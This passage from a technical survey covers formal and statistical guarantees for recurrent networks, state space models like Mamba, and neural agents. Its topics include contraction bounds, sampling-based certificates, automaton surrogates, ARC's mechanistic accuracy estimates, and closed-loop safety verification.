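|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chorales (negative log-likelihood) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Airline queries (F1 score) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Next word (perplexity) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Next character (bits) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The ordinary networks lost almost no accuracy. As Miller and Hardt point out, this means either that the task doesn't need long memory or that the unconstrained network didn't have it. The LSTMs did lose accuracy on text, where they had been much better than the ordinary networks.

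Part of that loss may come from the test for contraction rather than from contraction itself. If the gate on the old cell state can reach 0.9, Miller and Hardt's conditions require the absolute recurrent weights of that gate to sum to less than 0.01 in every row. The one-unit LSTM in the previous section, with recurrent weights of 0.1 and a largest gate value of 0.8, fails these conditions even though differences between its states provably shrink. Manchester and colleagues later noted that earlier families of contracting networks exclude some stable linear models, which their own family includes. Revay and colleagues used a more flexible design and found no loss relative to an LSTM on the aircraft vibration data.

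Miller and Hardt also argue that the unconstrained LSTMs were already stable in practice. They fed the models real text and used gradient ascent to look for the two hidden states whose distance shrank least. Even the worst pair they found moved closer together over about 80 steps for characters and 100 for words, which supports their claim but does not certify stability.

Average scores on such benchmarks are a weak test of rare long-range dependencies. A model can predict most words well and still lose an instruction that appeared once, thousands of words earlier. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) provides newer evidence that trained recurrent models retain earlier content. Wang and Reid gave lists of 80 words to language models from the Mamba family, described later in this section, and found that earlier words could still be read from the recurrent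 state at later positions. Eighty words is close to the span over which Miller and Hardt's LSTMs forgot, so the two findings are compatible. Neither shows how much today's models depend on inputs from thousands of steps back.

### Guarantees within a region

For tasks that do need long memory, the main approach is to require contraction only within separate regions of the state space. For example, if the neuron h_{t+1} = tanh(2h_t + x_t) starts in the region h ≥ 0.7 and every input lies within 0.3 of zero, it stays in that region. The argument of tanh is then at least 1.1, where the slope is at most 0.36. The distance between two runs in the region with the same inputs is therefore multiplied by at most 0.72 at each step.

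If the inputs to two runs in the region h ≥ 0.7 differ by up to ε at every step, the runs end up at most 1.28ε apart. Small disturbances fade, and the network keeps the stored bit because every state in this region is at least 1.4 away from every state in the mirror-image region, h ≤ −0.7.

Stronger inputs bring back the trade-off between memory and tightness. With inputs of up to 0.5, the neuron still cannot leave the region, but the factor rises to 0.974 and the limit on the difference rises to about 19ε.

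A certificate for the whole memory, including changes to the stored bit, needs three parts:

- **Holding.** For each region, the analyst proves that a set of inputs keeps the state inside and that runs approach each other there.
- **Writing.** For each change of region, the analyst proves that a set of inputs moves every state of the old region into the new one within a known number of steps. For this neuron, any input of at least 2.9 does so in one step, because tanh(−2 + 2.9) ≈ 0.716 even from the lowest possible state.
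- **Coverage.** The analyst shows that every input in use belongs to one of these sets.

With all three, the neuron provably works as a switch over any horizon, for any order of holding and writing. The proofs use invariants for holding and reachable sets for writing.

Coverage is the hardest part, because inputs between 0.3 and 2.9 belong to neither set. Better proofs can narrow this gap but cannot close it. If later inputs are zero, a single opposing input flips the bit only when its size exceeds the earlier threshold of about 1.915. Near that threshold, an arbitrarily small difference in the input can change which bit the neuron stores. Any network with a continuous update and two separate resting regions has such thresholds, so a useful certificate has to exclude some inputs.

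The number of regions is another obstacle. A network that stores 64 independent bits has 2⁶⁴ regions to certify, unless the analyst can certify each bit separately. To do that in a trained network, the analyst first has to find the bits, which may be spread over many neurons. Miller and Hardt's search on real text also restricts the inputs, but it checks for convergence between all pairs of states. If all pairs converge, the network has only one region and therefore no lasting memory of this kind.

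### State space models

The conflict is easier to analyse in state space models because their update is linear in the hidden state. The simplest version is h_t = A h_{t−1} + B x_t, with fixed matrices A and B. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, trained such a model to detect toxic comments. If the absolute values in every row of A sum to at most r, with r below 1, then changing each input coordinate by up to δ moves each state coordinate by at most δ‖B‖/(1 − r), however long the sequence is, where ‖B‖ is the largest row sum of absolute values in B. A training penalty on row sums of A above 1 raised the certified share of correctly classified comments from 41% to 59%.

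Thapliyal also presents the row-sum condition as necessary for certification over long sequences, but this claim is too strong. The matrix that rotates the square in an earlier section has row sums of 1.27, yet the square still shrinks by 10% a step. Only the interval method fails to certify it. The row-sum condition also limits memory, as described above. With r = 0.9, a word 22 steps before the end has at most a tenth of its original effect on the final state.

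In Mamba, the decay depends on the current input, so the matrix changes from step to step. *A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) warns that switching between stable matrices can produce unbounded states. For example, alternating the two stable matrices from the previous section, with rows (0.5, 2), (0, 0) and rows (0, 0), (2, 0.5), multiplies the vector (0, 1) by four every two steps. Mamba avoids this because its matrices are diagonal, so no coordinate of the state feeds into another within the recurrence.

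Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, call each coordinate a cell and write its update as a weighted average:

h_t = a_t h_{t−1} + (1 − a_t) c_t, with a_t = e^{−λΔ_t}.

The model computes the target c_t and the timescale Δ_t > 0 from the input, while λ > 0 is fixed after training. If c_t always lies between −M and M, a state that starts in this range stays there.

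Each step multiplies the gap between two runs with the same inputs by a_t. This factor is close to 1 when Δ_t is small, so without a minimum timescale, no single bound below 1 holds for a_t at every step. The argument that contraction limits memory therefore need not apply to this cell. For example, with λ = 1 and a starting state of zero, a first step with Δ = 3 and c = 1 moves the state to 0.95. After 1,000 more steps with Δ = 0.0001 and c = 0, the state is still 0.86.

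One might expect such slow decay to let errors pile up. The bound of Cao, Liu and colleagues does grow with the length of the sequence unless the timescale has a positive minimum, as Humphries and Midgley explain, because it measures changes in the timescale by subtraction. Humphries and Midgley use ratios instead. Suppose the timescales of two runs differ by a factor of at most e^ρ at every step and their targets by at most η. From a common start within the range, the states then satisfy

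|Δh_t| ≤ η + 2M(e^ρ − 1)

at every length, with no minimum timescale. The proof works because the change in a_t is at most (e^ρ − 1)(1 − a_t). A step that gives little weight to its new input can therefore add only a little error.

In the example, M = 1 and η = ρ = 0.01 give a bound of about 0.030, so these disturbances cannot reverse the sign of the stored 0.86. The bound still holds after 35,000 such steps, but by then the stored value has faded to 0.029, slightly below the bound. Unlike the neuron that stores a bit, the cell never corrects errors in its stored value. It averages them instead of amplifying them, so one bound can cover all inputs without a threshold.

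Humphries and Midgley also construct pairs of runs whose difference approaches η + 2M tanh(ρ/2), so for small ρ their bound is at most about twice the best possible. They need an upper limit on the timescale for Mamba's released code, which computes the input term slightly differently. The result doesn't cover Mamba-3, whose decay factors are complex numbers.

Verification becomes undecidable when a model's memory does not decay at all. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) describes a model whose first layer keeps two counters and carries their totals forward unchanged. Two counters are enough to simulate any computer, so no algorithm can decide for every such model whether some input sequence makes it accept. The problem becomes decidable if the analyst limits the sequence length or the number of bits per value. It is then NP-complete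 for a length limit written in unary and PSPACE-complete for diagonal models with a constant number of bits, so no known algorithm is fast on all large models.

### From one layer to a whole model

A Mamba block surrounds these cells with other operations. *Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control* (2026) lists convolutions, changing timescales and products of network outputs among the reasons the whole network's stability is hard to prove. It only sketches how to derive local Lipschitz bounds.

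Normalisation rescales the vector entering each block, so with 64 coordinates none can exceed about 7.9 before the learned scaling. This limits c_t for every possible input and supplies the M in the bound. But when all the coordinates of the raw input are nearly equal, normalisation magnifies tiny differences between them. In one model that Humphries and Midgley trained, it amplified changes by a factor of at most 3.9 on real inputs and about 653 on a constant input.

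Gating multiplies the cells' output by another function of the input. A change in either factor is multiplied by the size of the other, so a certificate for all inputs has to assume that both factors take their largest values.

Humphries and Midgley measured the result on two small models with two blocks each, trained on one day of stock-market data. For the first block of one model, the certificate allows an output to change by up to 9.3 million times the change in the normalised input. Across both models, the certificates were about 300,000 to 3.2 million times as large as the changes that gradient attacks found. The attacks give only lower bounds on the largest possible change, but most of the gap appears to come from the certificates being loose. For small changes around a known input, a local calculation came within a factor of 12.7 of the attacks.

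Humphries and Midgley estimate that the gate and output projection together loosened the bound by a factor of 98 to 147, while the recurrence loosened it by a factor of 18 to 39. The certificate is the same at step 10 and step 5,000, so its weakness comes mostly from operations within a single step.

Stacking the blocks would make the bound much larger, because the limits for successive blocks multiply. A limit for the raw input of that first block would also have to include the factor of 653, which would bring the naive total to about six billion. Humphries and Midgley did not combine the blocks.

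Rounding is a further problem for cells with long memory. The number format bfloat16, which many language models use, has no value between about 0.996 and 1, so a decay factor of 0.9999 rounds to exactly 1. The cell then adds new input without forgetting anything, and the proof no longer applies.

Existing formal results on state space models cover linear classifiers, single cells and single blocks, but none certifies a released language model.

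## Guarantees from sampling and from understanding the network

The certificates described so far cover every input in a stated set, but for large networks they are often too loose to use or impossible to compute. It is much easier to support the weaker claim that the network violates the property with at most a small probability when inputs come from a stated probability distribution. An analyst can test this claim just by running the network. However, the guarantee permits some violations, and it depends on the distribution as well as the network.

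### How many runs are enough

Suppose an analyst draws n input sequences independently, runs the network on each and sees no violation. If the true violation probability were ε or more, this would happen with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.01, that falls below 10⁻⁶ when

n ≥ ln(10⁶) / (−ln 0.99) ≈ 13.816 / 0.01005 ≈ 1,375.

If all 1,375 runs are clean, the violation probability is below 1% with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶. The confidence level accounts for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample. If the network failed in 1% of runs or more, the probability of drawing 1,375 clean runs would be at most one in a million.

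For small ε, the required number of runs is close to ln(1/β)/ε, where β is the accepted chance of being misled. Raising confidence by reducing β from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² only doubles this number, but ruling out rarer failures by reducing ε from 1% to 0.01% multiplies it by 100, to about 138,000 when β is 10⁻⁶. The number doesn't depend on the size of the network.

The weaker claim does not rule out rare failures. Suppose the neuron that stores a bit, h_{t+1} = tanh(2h_t + x_t), starts at +0.957 and each input is +0.55 or −0.55 with equal probability. As calculated earlier, constant inputs of −0.55 first turn the state negative at step 26. Changing any one of those 26 inputs to +0.55 keeps the state positive throughout. Exactly one of the 2²⁶ possible sequences therefore flips the bit within 26 steps, a probability of about 1 in 67 million. A sample of 1,375 runs has about a 1 in 49,000 chance of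 including that sequence. The sample correctly supports the claim that fewer than 1% of runs flip the bit, but an adversary who controls the inputs can flip it every time. For the same reason, random sampling is a poor guide to worst-case amplification, as Hamelbeck and Schiffer found.

### Why whole runs should be sampled

Now suppose the analyst has shown only that the violation probability is at most 10⁻⁴ at each step. Over 10,000 steps, the union bound, which adds up the probabilities, gives a limit of 1 and so says nothing. If the steps were independent and each had a violation probability of exactly 10⁻⁴, the chance of at least one violation would be

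1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

The steps of a recurrent network are not independent, because the hidden state links them. The same probability of violation per step could arise if 0.01% of runs fail at every step and the rest have no violations, or if every run has exactly one violation, at a random step.

Sampling whole runs avoids this problem. Each run counts as one sample and fails if any of its steps fails. If 1,375 runs of 10,000 steps all pass, fewer than 1% of such runs fail, however the steps depend on each other. Proving the same thing with the union bound would require showing that the probability of failure per step is below 10⁻⁶, which would take about 13.8 million independent samples, each from its own run.

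The horizon is still finite, and a small probability of failure per run adds up over many runs. If each run has a 1% chance of failure, the chance that at least one of 100 independent runs fails is 63%.

### The scenario approach

The same reasoning can find a bound as well as test one. Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Neural Networks*, looked for the smallest radius ρ such that a network's outputs stay within ρ of zero throughout a run. They used the scenario approach, a method from control engineering that replaces infinitely many constraints with a random sample of them. Each scenario consists of a random starting state and a random input sequence. The procedure runs the network on N scenarios, records the largest output in each, and takes the largest of these values as ρ. With confidence 1 − β, a new run then exceeds ρ with probability at most ε, provided that

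N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1).

For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, this gives 2,964 scenarios. The formula comes from a more general theorem and requires more runs than this problem needs. The estimate ρ can fall below the level that 1% of runs exceed only if all N sampled runs fall below it, which has probability 0.99^N, so 1,375 scenarios would be enough.

Bonassi and colleagues tested an LSTM with five cells that imitates a simulated chemical plant for neutralising acid. Each run lasted 2,000 steps of 10 seconds. The input stayed at a random level for 300 to 2,000 seconds and then jumped to another. They repeated the calculation for ten limits on the size of the input and did the same for the simulated plant. The two sets of bounds were nearly equal, which suggests that the LSTM doesn't produce physically meaningless outputs under inputs of this kind.

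Each input level lasts at least 30 steps, so the sample can't include an input that alternates at every step, and the guarantee doesn't cover it. Bonassi and colleagues therefore require the class of inputs to match the way operators run the plant.

They also trained the LSTM under inequalities that guarantee input-to-state stability. In their later survey, Bonassi and colleagues write that the method is viable only if both the plant and the network have this property. That seems too strict for a fixed horizon, since the counting argument needs only independent runs from the stated distribution. Stability is still useful because it limits the size of the violations in the remaining 1% of runs, about which the sample alone gives no information.

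### Certifying a single step

An inductive proof covers every horizon by checking one step, and one can try to check that step by sampling. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) developed certificates of this kind in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the claim holds with high confidence but may have a small rate of exceptions. They study systems of the form x_{t+1} = f(x_t, d_t), where the analyst knows neither f nor the distribution of the disturbance d_t but can observe transitions. The disturbances must be independent and identically distributed across steps. A recurrent network with random, independent inputs fits this description, although the method isn't specific to neural networks.

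In the experiments, the certificate gives confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶ that at least 95% of the states in a safe set, measured by volume, have at least a 95% chance of remaining in the set at the next step. Because the fraction is measured by volume, the analyst draws states uniformly from the set.

Counting how many random pairs of state and disturbance leave can support this claim. If more than 5% of states had more than a 5% chance of leaving, then more than 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of pairs would leave. So it is enough to show that at most 0.25% of pairs leave, which takes 5,520 clean samples by the earlier formula.

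Wu and colleagues used 15,053 samples for systems with two state variables and 114,253 for one with seven, because they also fit a barrier function to the data. In their simplest method, the barrier function adds nothing to the one-step claim. The method accepts exactly when every sampled next state is safe, because a function that is zero throughout the safe set then meets all the sampled conditions. Fitting a barrier function also makes the method harder to scale. Judging by the sample sizes, the number of coefficients doubles with each added state variable, so a network with 64 hidden neurons would need 2⁶⁴ coefficients.

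A second version tests each sampled state with several disturbances. With 1,000 states and one disturbance each, it guaranteed 80% of the states an 80% chance of staying safe. With ten disturbances per state, that chance rose to 96%. This helps when new states are hard to obtain. When they are easy to obtain, 10,000 different states with one disturbance each would give about 98% under the simpler method's formula. Another version gives each state its own safety probability, which is useful when some disturbances lead out of the set.

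Wu and colleagues propose applying the guarantee again at every step while the system runs. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the safety of every trajectory, but in fact every trajectory can still become unsafe. For example, if a ReLU neuron's state rises by 0.01 at every step and the safe set is 0 to 1, the next state is certain to be safe from 99% of the safe set. Yet every run leaves the set within 101 steps, because the state keeps rising until it reaches the remaining 1%.

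Induction works because the one-step condition holds without exception. If it fails on even a small set of states, the network's dynamics may lead runs straight into that set, so the set's volume doesn't limit how often runs reach it. Even if every visited state had a 95% chance of being followed by a safe one, the chance of 100 safe steps in a row would be 0.6%.

### Replacing the network with an automaton

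Some recurrent networks read symbols from a finite alphabet and give a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a document is valid. An analyst can try to find a simpler description of such a network and verify that instead. *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2022) uses a deterministic finite automaton, which moves between a fixed number of states as it reads symbols and accepts a sequence if it finishes in an accepting state.

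The specification is also an automaton. For example, it might accept only documents in which every opening tag eventually has a closing tag after it. The network satisfies the specification if the automaton accepts every sequence that the network accepts. The procedure works as follows:

1. The learning algorithm L\* asks the network to classify chosen sequences and proposes an automaton H that agrees with the answers.
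2. A model checker, a program that explores all the states of a finite system, determines whether the specification accepts everything that H accepts.
3. If it doesn't, the checker returns a sequence that H accepts and the specification rejects. If the network accepts this sequence too, the procedure has found a real error and stops. Otherwise, L\* uses the sequence to correct H.
4. If H passes the check, the procedure draws random sequences and looks for one that the network accepts and H rejects. It gives any such sequence to L\*. If it finds none, it reports that the network satisfies the property.

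The same procedure can check robustness to edits. For a suitable set of sequences, an automaton can also describe all versions within a fixed number of insertions, deletions and substitutions. The procedure then searches for an edited sequence that changes the network's answer. The guarantees in earlier sections, which limit changes in the numbers fed to the network, don't cover insertions or deletions.

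The conference version, *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), reports that the method finds short counterexamples quickly. If a counterexample takes H around a loop, the method can repeat that part of the sequence to produce longer candidate counterexamples, which may reveal a systematic fault in the network. In Khmelnitsky and colleagues' experiments, alternating between learning and checking had advantages over random testing alone and over extracting the whole automaton before checking it.

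### When the automaton and the network differ

The model checker covers sequences of every length, but its result applies only to H. Only the random test in step 4 relates H to the network. If the network accepts a sequence that the specification rejects, the network and H disagree on it, because H passed the check and so must reject that sequence. The random test bounds the probability of such a disagreement by ε, with a stated confidence.

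Random testing of the network against the specification would give the same guarantee without an automaton. The automaton helps find errors because it provides candidate sequences that random testing might take a long time to find. If the search finds no errors, the exact check of H doesn't strengthen the guarantee for the network.

The guarantee also weakens with length. Khmelnitsky and colleagues generate random sequences, stopping with a fixed probability before each new symbol. If that probability is 1%, the average length is 99, and only about 1 sequence in 23,000 has 1,000 symbols or more. A network that fails on all of these long sequences could still satisfy a claim with ε = 0.01%.

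They set the number of test sequences with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an observed frequency. For ε = 0.01 and confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶, the inequality requires 72,544 sequences. The earlier argument for clean runs requires only 1,375 to reach the same conclusion.

When an automaton is extracted from a network and checked only afterwards, a counterexample may be an error in the automaton that the network doesn't share. *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Visca and Yovine, 2020) avoids this by learning an automaton for the violations themselves, that is, the sequences that the network accepts and the property forbids. L\* can propose a nonempty set of violations only after the network has accepted a forbidden sequence, so any error the method reports is real. If the learned set is empty, the violation probability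 is at most ε with the chosen confidence. The property doesn't have to be an automaton and can even be another neural network.

One experiment extracted finite automata from a network trained to recognise balanced brackets on 500,000 sequences of up to 20 symbols. At the strictest setting, extraction took about 12 seconds on average and used about 295,000 test sequences. This gave a bound of about 0.000034 on the probability that the automaton and the network disagree. However, no finite automaton can recognise balanced brackets at every depth. An automaton with ten states must be in the same state at two of the first eleven depths, so it misclassifies some sequence. If the network has learned to count correctly, the automaton disagrees with it on some deeply nested sequences, which random sampling seldom produces.

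Because L\* may never finish on such a network, Mayr and colleagues limit the number of states and the length of the sequences it can query. If L\* stops early with disagreements left, they calculate a looser bound from the number of disagreements.

### Estimating accuracy from the weights

The figure of 1 in 67 million for the neuron that stores a bit came from an argument about how the neuron works. Estimating it by sampling would have taken hundreds of millions of runs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to turn such arguments into a general method for producing what it calls mechanistic estimates, which are numbers deduced from a model's structure instead of inferred from examples.

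ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, provides test cases for this work. It contains recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has studied one family most closely, recurrent ReLU networks that report the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They have no biases and follow the equations

h_{t+1} = ReLU(W_h h_t + W_x x_t), scores = W_out h_n.

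The network outputs the position with the highest score. The aim is to explain its accuracy when the inputs are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution.

The network with two inputs and two hidden neurons has 10 parameters. ARC built a perfect version by hand, with W_x = (1, −1), W_h with rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and W_out with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). After the first input, the neurons hold ReLU(x_0) and ReLU(−x_0). After the second, they hold ReLU(x_1 − x_0) and ReLU(x_0 − x_1). The scores are therefore x_1 − x_0 for the first position and x_0 − x_1 for the second, which proves that the smaller number gets the higher score for every pair of different inputs.

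The trained version isn't quite as exact. The difference between its scores has the form a_0 x_0 − a_1 x_1, with different coefficients in different regions of the plane. In the two regions where errors occur, a_0 and a_1 are equal to within about 1 part in 2¹¹. The network errs only in the two thin wedges between its decision boundary and the line x_0 = x_1, which together span about 2⁻¹¹ radians. The input distribution is the same in every direction, so the error rate is about 2⁻¹¹/(2π), or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a few operations, whereas sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to reach similar precision.

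ARC judges such estimates in two ways. The practical test compares their average squared error with that of random sampling using the same amount of compute. The stricter test, surprise accounting, counts how much information about the weights the explanation uses. Checking one sign counts as one bit, for example, and the explanation of the 10-parameter network uses about 40 bits in total. ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no larger than the information that training used to select the network.

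### Where understanding stops

The next network has four hidden neurons, three inputs and 32 parameters, and is 98.5% accurate. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC describes this network as more or less fully understood, though with some doubt.

The network with 16 hidden neurons, ten inputs and 432 parameters is 95.3% accurate, and ARC has only a partial explanation. Two of its neurons approximately follow the rules

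p_{t+1} = ReLU(p_t + q_t), q_{t+1} = ReLU(x_t − p_t − q_t).

The sum of p and q is the largest input so far, or zero if every input has been negative. For inputs 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the pair (p, q) goes from (0, 0) to (0, 0.5), then (0.5, 0), then (0.5, 0.4), which adds up to 0.9. If the weights are exact, this holds for any number of steps, by induction. Three more neurons approximately compute the maximum excluding one recent input, minus the latest input, or a closely related quantity.

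ARC used this idea to build by hand a network with 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections, and ARC couldn't match them to parts of the handmade one. It also hasn't accounted for the error from treating approximate weights as exact, so the explanation doesn't yet yield a competitive estimate of the network's accuracy.

Sampling is hard to beat on a network this small. Running the network on ten thousand random sequences gives an estimate of its accuracy with a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. This takes about 29 million multiplications, a fraction of a second on a computer. ARC says that matching sampling with a mechanistic estimate would be a major research breakthrough for most of the larger networks in the collection.

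A mechanistic estimate is also weaker than a proof. It can err in either direction and need not come with an error bound. ARC checks its methods by adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many altered networks, so a low average doesn't rule out a large error on one of them. The methods also estimate average accuracy over a chosen distribution of inputs, and a network with 99.99% accuracy can still fail on inputs that an adversary selects. They may have an advantage for very rare failures, where sampling takes too long and a worst-case guarantee may be false or too hard to prove.

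Several replies to the post analysed the 432-parameter network. One reader modelled four of its neurons as linear combinations of the largest and second-largest inputs so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. The model fit well, but the reader called the explanation far from complete. Another reader found that removing almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy, and that zeroing all but the two largest inputs raised it to 100%. Someone replied asking for an estimate of the network's accuracy, and noted that this would mean deducing correlations from the weights instead of observing them. The reader then worked out which ReLUs are active after each large input, which reduces the later steps to a single matrix, but was unsure whether this met the request.

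## What a certificate says about a deployed agent

Most of the proofs described so far start from a set of inputs that the analyst fixes in advance. But an agent's actions help determine what it observes next, forming a closed loop. An error in one output changes later inputs, so a bound on the network alone doesn't bound the agent's behavior.

The forgetful neuron, h_{t+1} = tanh(0.5 h_t + x_t), shows what can go wrong. If the inputs to two runs never differ by more than 0.01, the states of runs from the same start never differ by more than 0.02. Now suppose the environment multiplies the neuron's state by 1.5 and returns it as the next input, so that x_t = 1.5 h_t. The loop becomes

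h_{t+1} = tanh(2 h_t),

which is the neuron that stores a bit, so two runs that start almost together can end at opposite resting values. The earlier proof is still true, but it assumes that the inputs stay close, and in this loop they move apart along with the states.

The environment can also have the opposite effect. If it returns −1.5 times the state, the neuron with a = 2 becomes the forgetful one. So a network that fails a stability test on its own can still be part of a stable agent.

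By the small-gain theorem, a loop is stable if the network amplifies differences by at most γ, the environment amplifies them by at most g, and γg is below 1. The forgetful neuron has γ = 2, so the loop passes this test when g is below 0.5. For positive feedback this limit is exact, because the total weight 0.5 + g reaches 1 at g = 0.5. For negative feedback the test is too strict, because the loop remains stable until g reaches 1.5. A tighter analysis has to treat the network and the environment together.

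### Agents with recurrent networks

*Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) describes an environment by its possible states, what the agent observes in each state, and how each action changes the state. The agent is a ReLU recurrent network that chooses an action based on all observations so far. If linear constraints can describe the environment, the first k steps of the whole system can be written as a mixed-integer linear program. A solver searches for a run that violates the property being checked. If it finds none, the property holds for k steps. The method is sound and complete for any finite horizon, provided the solver has enough time.

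They tested it on a network with 16 hidden units that had learned to balance a pendulum by pushing with a force of +1 or −1 at each step. The pendulum started up to 2.8 degrees to the right, either at rest or moving further right. They checked whether it could be more than a given angle to the left after n steps, for n up to 8. With a limit of 2.57 degrees, the solver found a violation after 3 steps. In that run the pendulum started upright and at rest, and the agent kept applying the negative force until the pendulum had tilted 2.64 degrees to the left and was still falling.

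The way the tool unrolled the network greatly affected the program's size and solving time. One version multiplied every observation by the input weights at the start and carried the 16 results forward until the network used them. The other carried the two original numbers, the pendulum's angle and speed. At 8 steps, the second version reduced the program from 11,130 variables to 4,970 and, with the widest angle limit, cut the solving time from 693 seconds to 0.7.

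Even the smaller program grows faster than the number of steps, because the tool adds a new unrolled copy of the network for each action. Eight actions require copies of length 1 to 8, which repeat much of the same calculation. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) avoids this repetition by computing the possible hidden states at each step from those at the previous step. Its environments can also be non-deterministic, so one action may lead to any of several next states.

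Verifying an agent over a finite horizon is easier than over an unlimited one. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every system made up of a neural agent and its environment, whether the system will ever reach a given state. This is true even for feedforward agents, which have no memory of their own, because the environment can serve as memory.

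Hosseini and Lomuscio therefore offer a sound but incomplete method for proving that a condition C always holds. They compute a set containing every action the agent could take while its observations come from states that satisfy C. They then check that every action in this set, taken from any state that satisfies C, leads to a state that also satisfies C. If so, C holds after any number of steps, by induction.

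The check can fail on a safe agent because it ignores how the agent's action depends on the state. Suppose a position p starts between −1 and 1, and the agent always moves it halfway to zero, so p_{t+1} = p_t + u_t with u_t = −0.5 p_t. The position never leaves the range. The actions lie between −0.5 and 0.5, but the check combines the position 1 with the action +0.5, which the agent never takes there, and gets 1.5. If the environment also damps the motion, with p_{t+1} = 0.4 p_t + u_t, the worst combination gives 0.9, which is within the range, so the proof succeeds.

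Hosseini and Lomuscio's three-page paper contains no experiments. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) extends the approach to several agents, to state space models and to all of linear temporal logic, a language for properties such as "always" and "eventually". On simulated tasks from Gymnasium and PettingZoo, its method verified properties with no time limit and cut verification times for bounded properties by about a factor of ten.

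### A controller and a machine together

Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, study a feedforward controller connected to a machine. The machine's state carries information from one step to the next, so the loop as a whole is recurrent. They bound the activation functions with quadratic constraints, but only over the range the neurons use.

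The range of x matters in the system x_{t+1} = 1.2 x_t − tanh(x_t), where the machine amplifies errors by 20% per step and the controller subtracts tanh(x_t). If the proof assumes only that tanh(x) is between 0 and x, it must allow for a controller that does nothing, in which case the error would grow. But for x between −1 and 1, the magnitude of tanh(x) is at least 0.762|x|, so the next error is at most 0.438 times the present one. The state therefore stays between −1 and 1, and the same bound holds at every step.

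A certificate in this example has to be limited to a region of starting states, because no proof could cover all of them. The controller's output never exceeds 1 in magnitude, and once the state is beyond about 5, the machine adds more error per step than the controller can remove.

Yin and colleagues look for an ellipsoidal region in the same way. They choose a range for the inputs to the first layer and compute the resulting ranges in later layers. They then use a semidefinite program to search for an ellipsoid in which the first-layer inputs stay in range and a storage function falls at every step. This guarantees that every run that starts in the ellipsoid stays there over an unlimited horizon and approaches the resting state.

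The method certified two controllers, each with two layers of 32 tanh neurons. The first balanced a simulated pendulum with limited motor torque, and the proof covered the nonlinear effect of gravity for angles up to 42 degrees. The second steered a car, modelled with four state variables, at 28 metres per second. Its proof allowed for steering system errors of up to 10%, modelled as an unknown linear system. Constraints connecting successive steps enlarged the certified region, and the reported determinants imply that its volume grew by about 85%.

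### Planning with reachable sets on a robot

A robot can also compute reachable sets while it works. In Shen and Chou (2026), *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, a planner repeats the following steps:

1. Measure the robot's state and enclose it in a box that allows for error.
2. Propose many sequences of actions.
3. For each sequence, compute the reachable set through a learned model of the robot and its surroundings.
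4. Give each sequence a score for progress on the task, with a penalty if the set includes unsafe states.
5. Carry out the first few actions of the best plan, then measure again.

A graphics processor evaluates the candidates in parallel. On a Kuka robot arm pushing a T-shaped object, the planner produced about 10 plans per second, or 5 with an extra refinement step. Shen and Chou call this hardware test qualitative, so it shows the calculation is fast enough but doesn't measure how often it prevents failures.

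In a simulation of six connected quadrotors with 72 state variables in total, computing the reachable sets for 100 steps of 0.02 seconds each took about 0.2 seconds. In the position coordinates, the sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as those estimated from 100,000 random samples.

Longer horizons were harder. The table compares the volumes of the certified and densely sampled sets for a single quadrotor. It gives horizons as multiples of the standard test length.

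| Certified system | 1× | 2× | 3× | 4× | 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model in discrete time | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.88 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| Controller in continuous time | 1.86 | 2.16 | 3.83 | 3.87 | 18.6 |
| The same controller, with splitting | 1.92 | 2.98 | 3.83 | 3.04 | 6.24 |

These medians cover only the runs with finite sets. For the continuous-time controller, the calculation gave infinite sets in 42% of runs without splitting and 24% with it, so the table understates how loose the sets are.

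Replanning from a new measurement avoids much of this growth, but a series of safe short plans doesn't guarantee safety forever. A car can have a safe plan for the next second and still be moving too fast to stop before a wall just beyond that horizon. Control engineers solve this by requiring every plan to end in an invariant set, such as standing still in a safe place. If the next search finds no safe plan, the robot can complete its previous plan and stop. Shen and Chou's planner also penalises unsafe plans rather than forbidding them, so the robot would need a separate check before it relied on the chosen plan.

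### Five premises between a proof and a safe agent

To conclude from a certificate that a deployed agent is safe, an engineer needs five premises:

- The deployed weights and arithmetic are the ones the analyst verified.
- The inputs stay in the assumed set.
- The environment model contains everything the real environment can do.
- The property captures the harm.
- The horizon covers the whole deployment.

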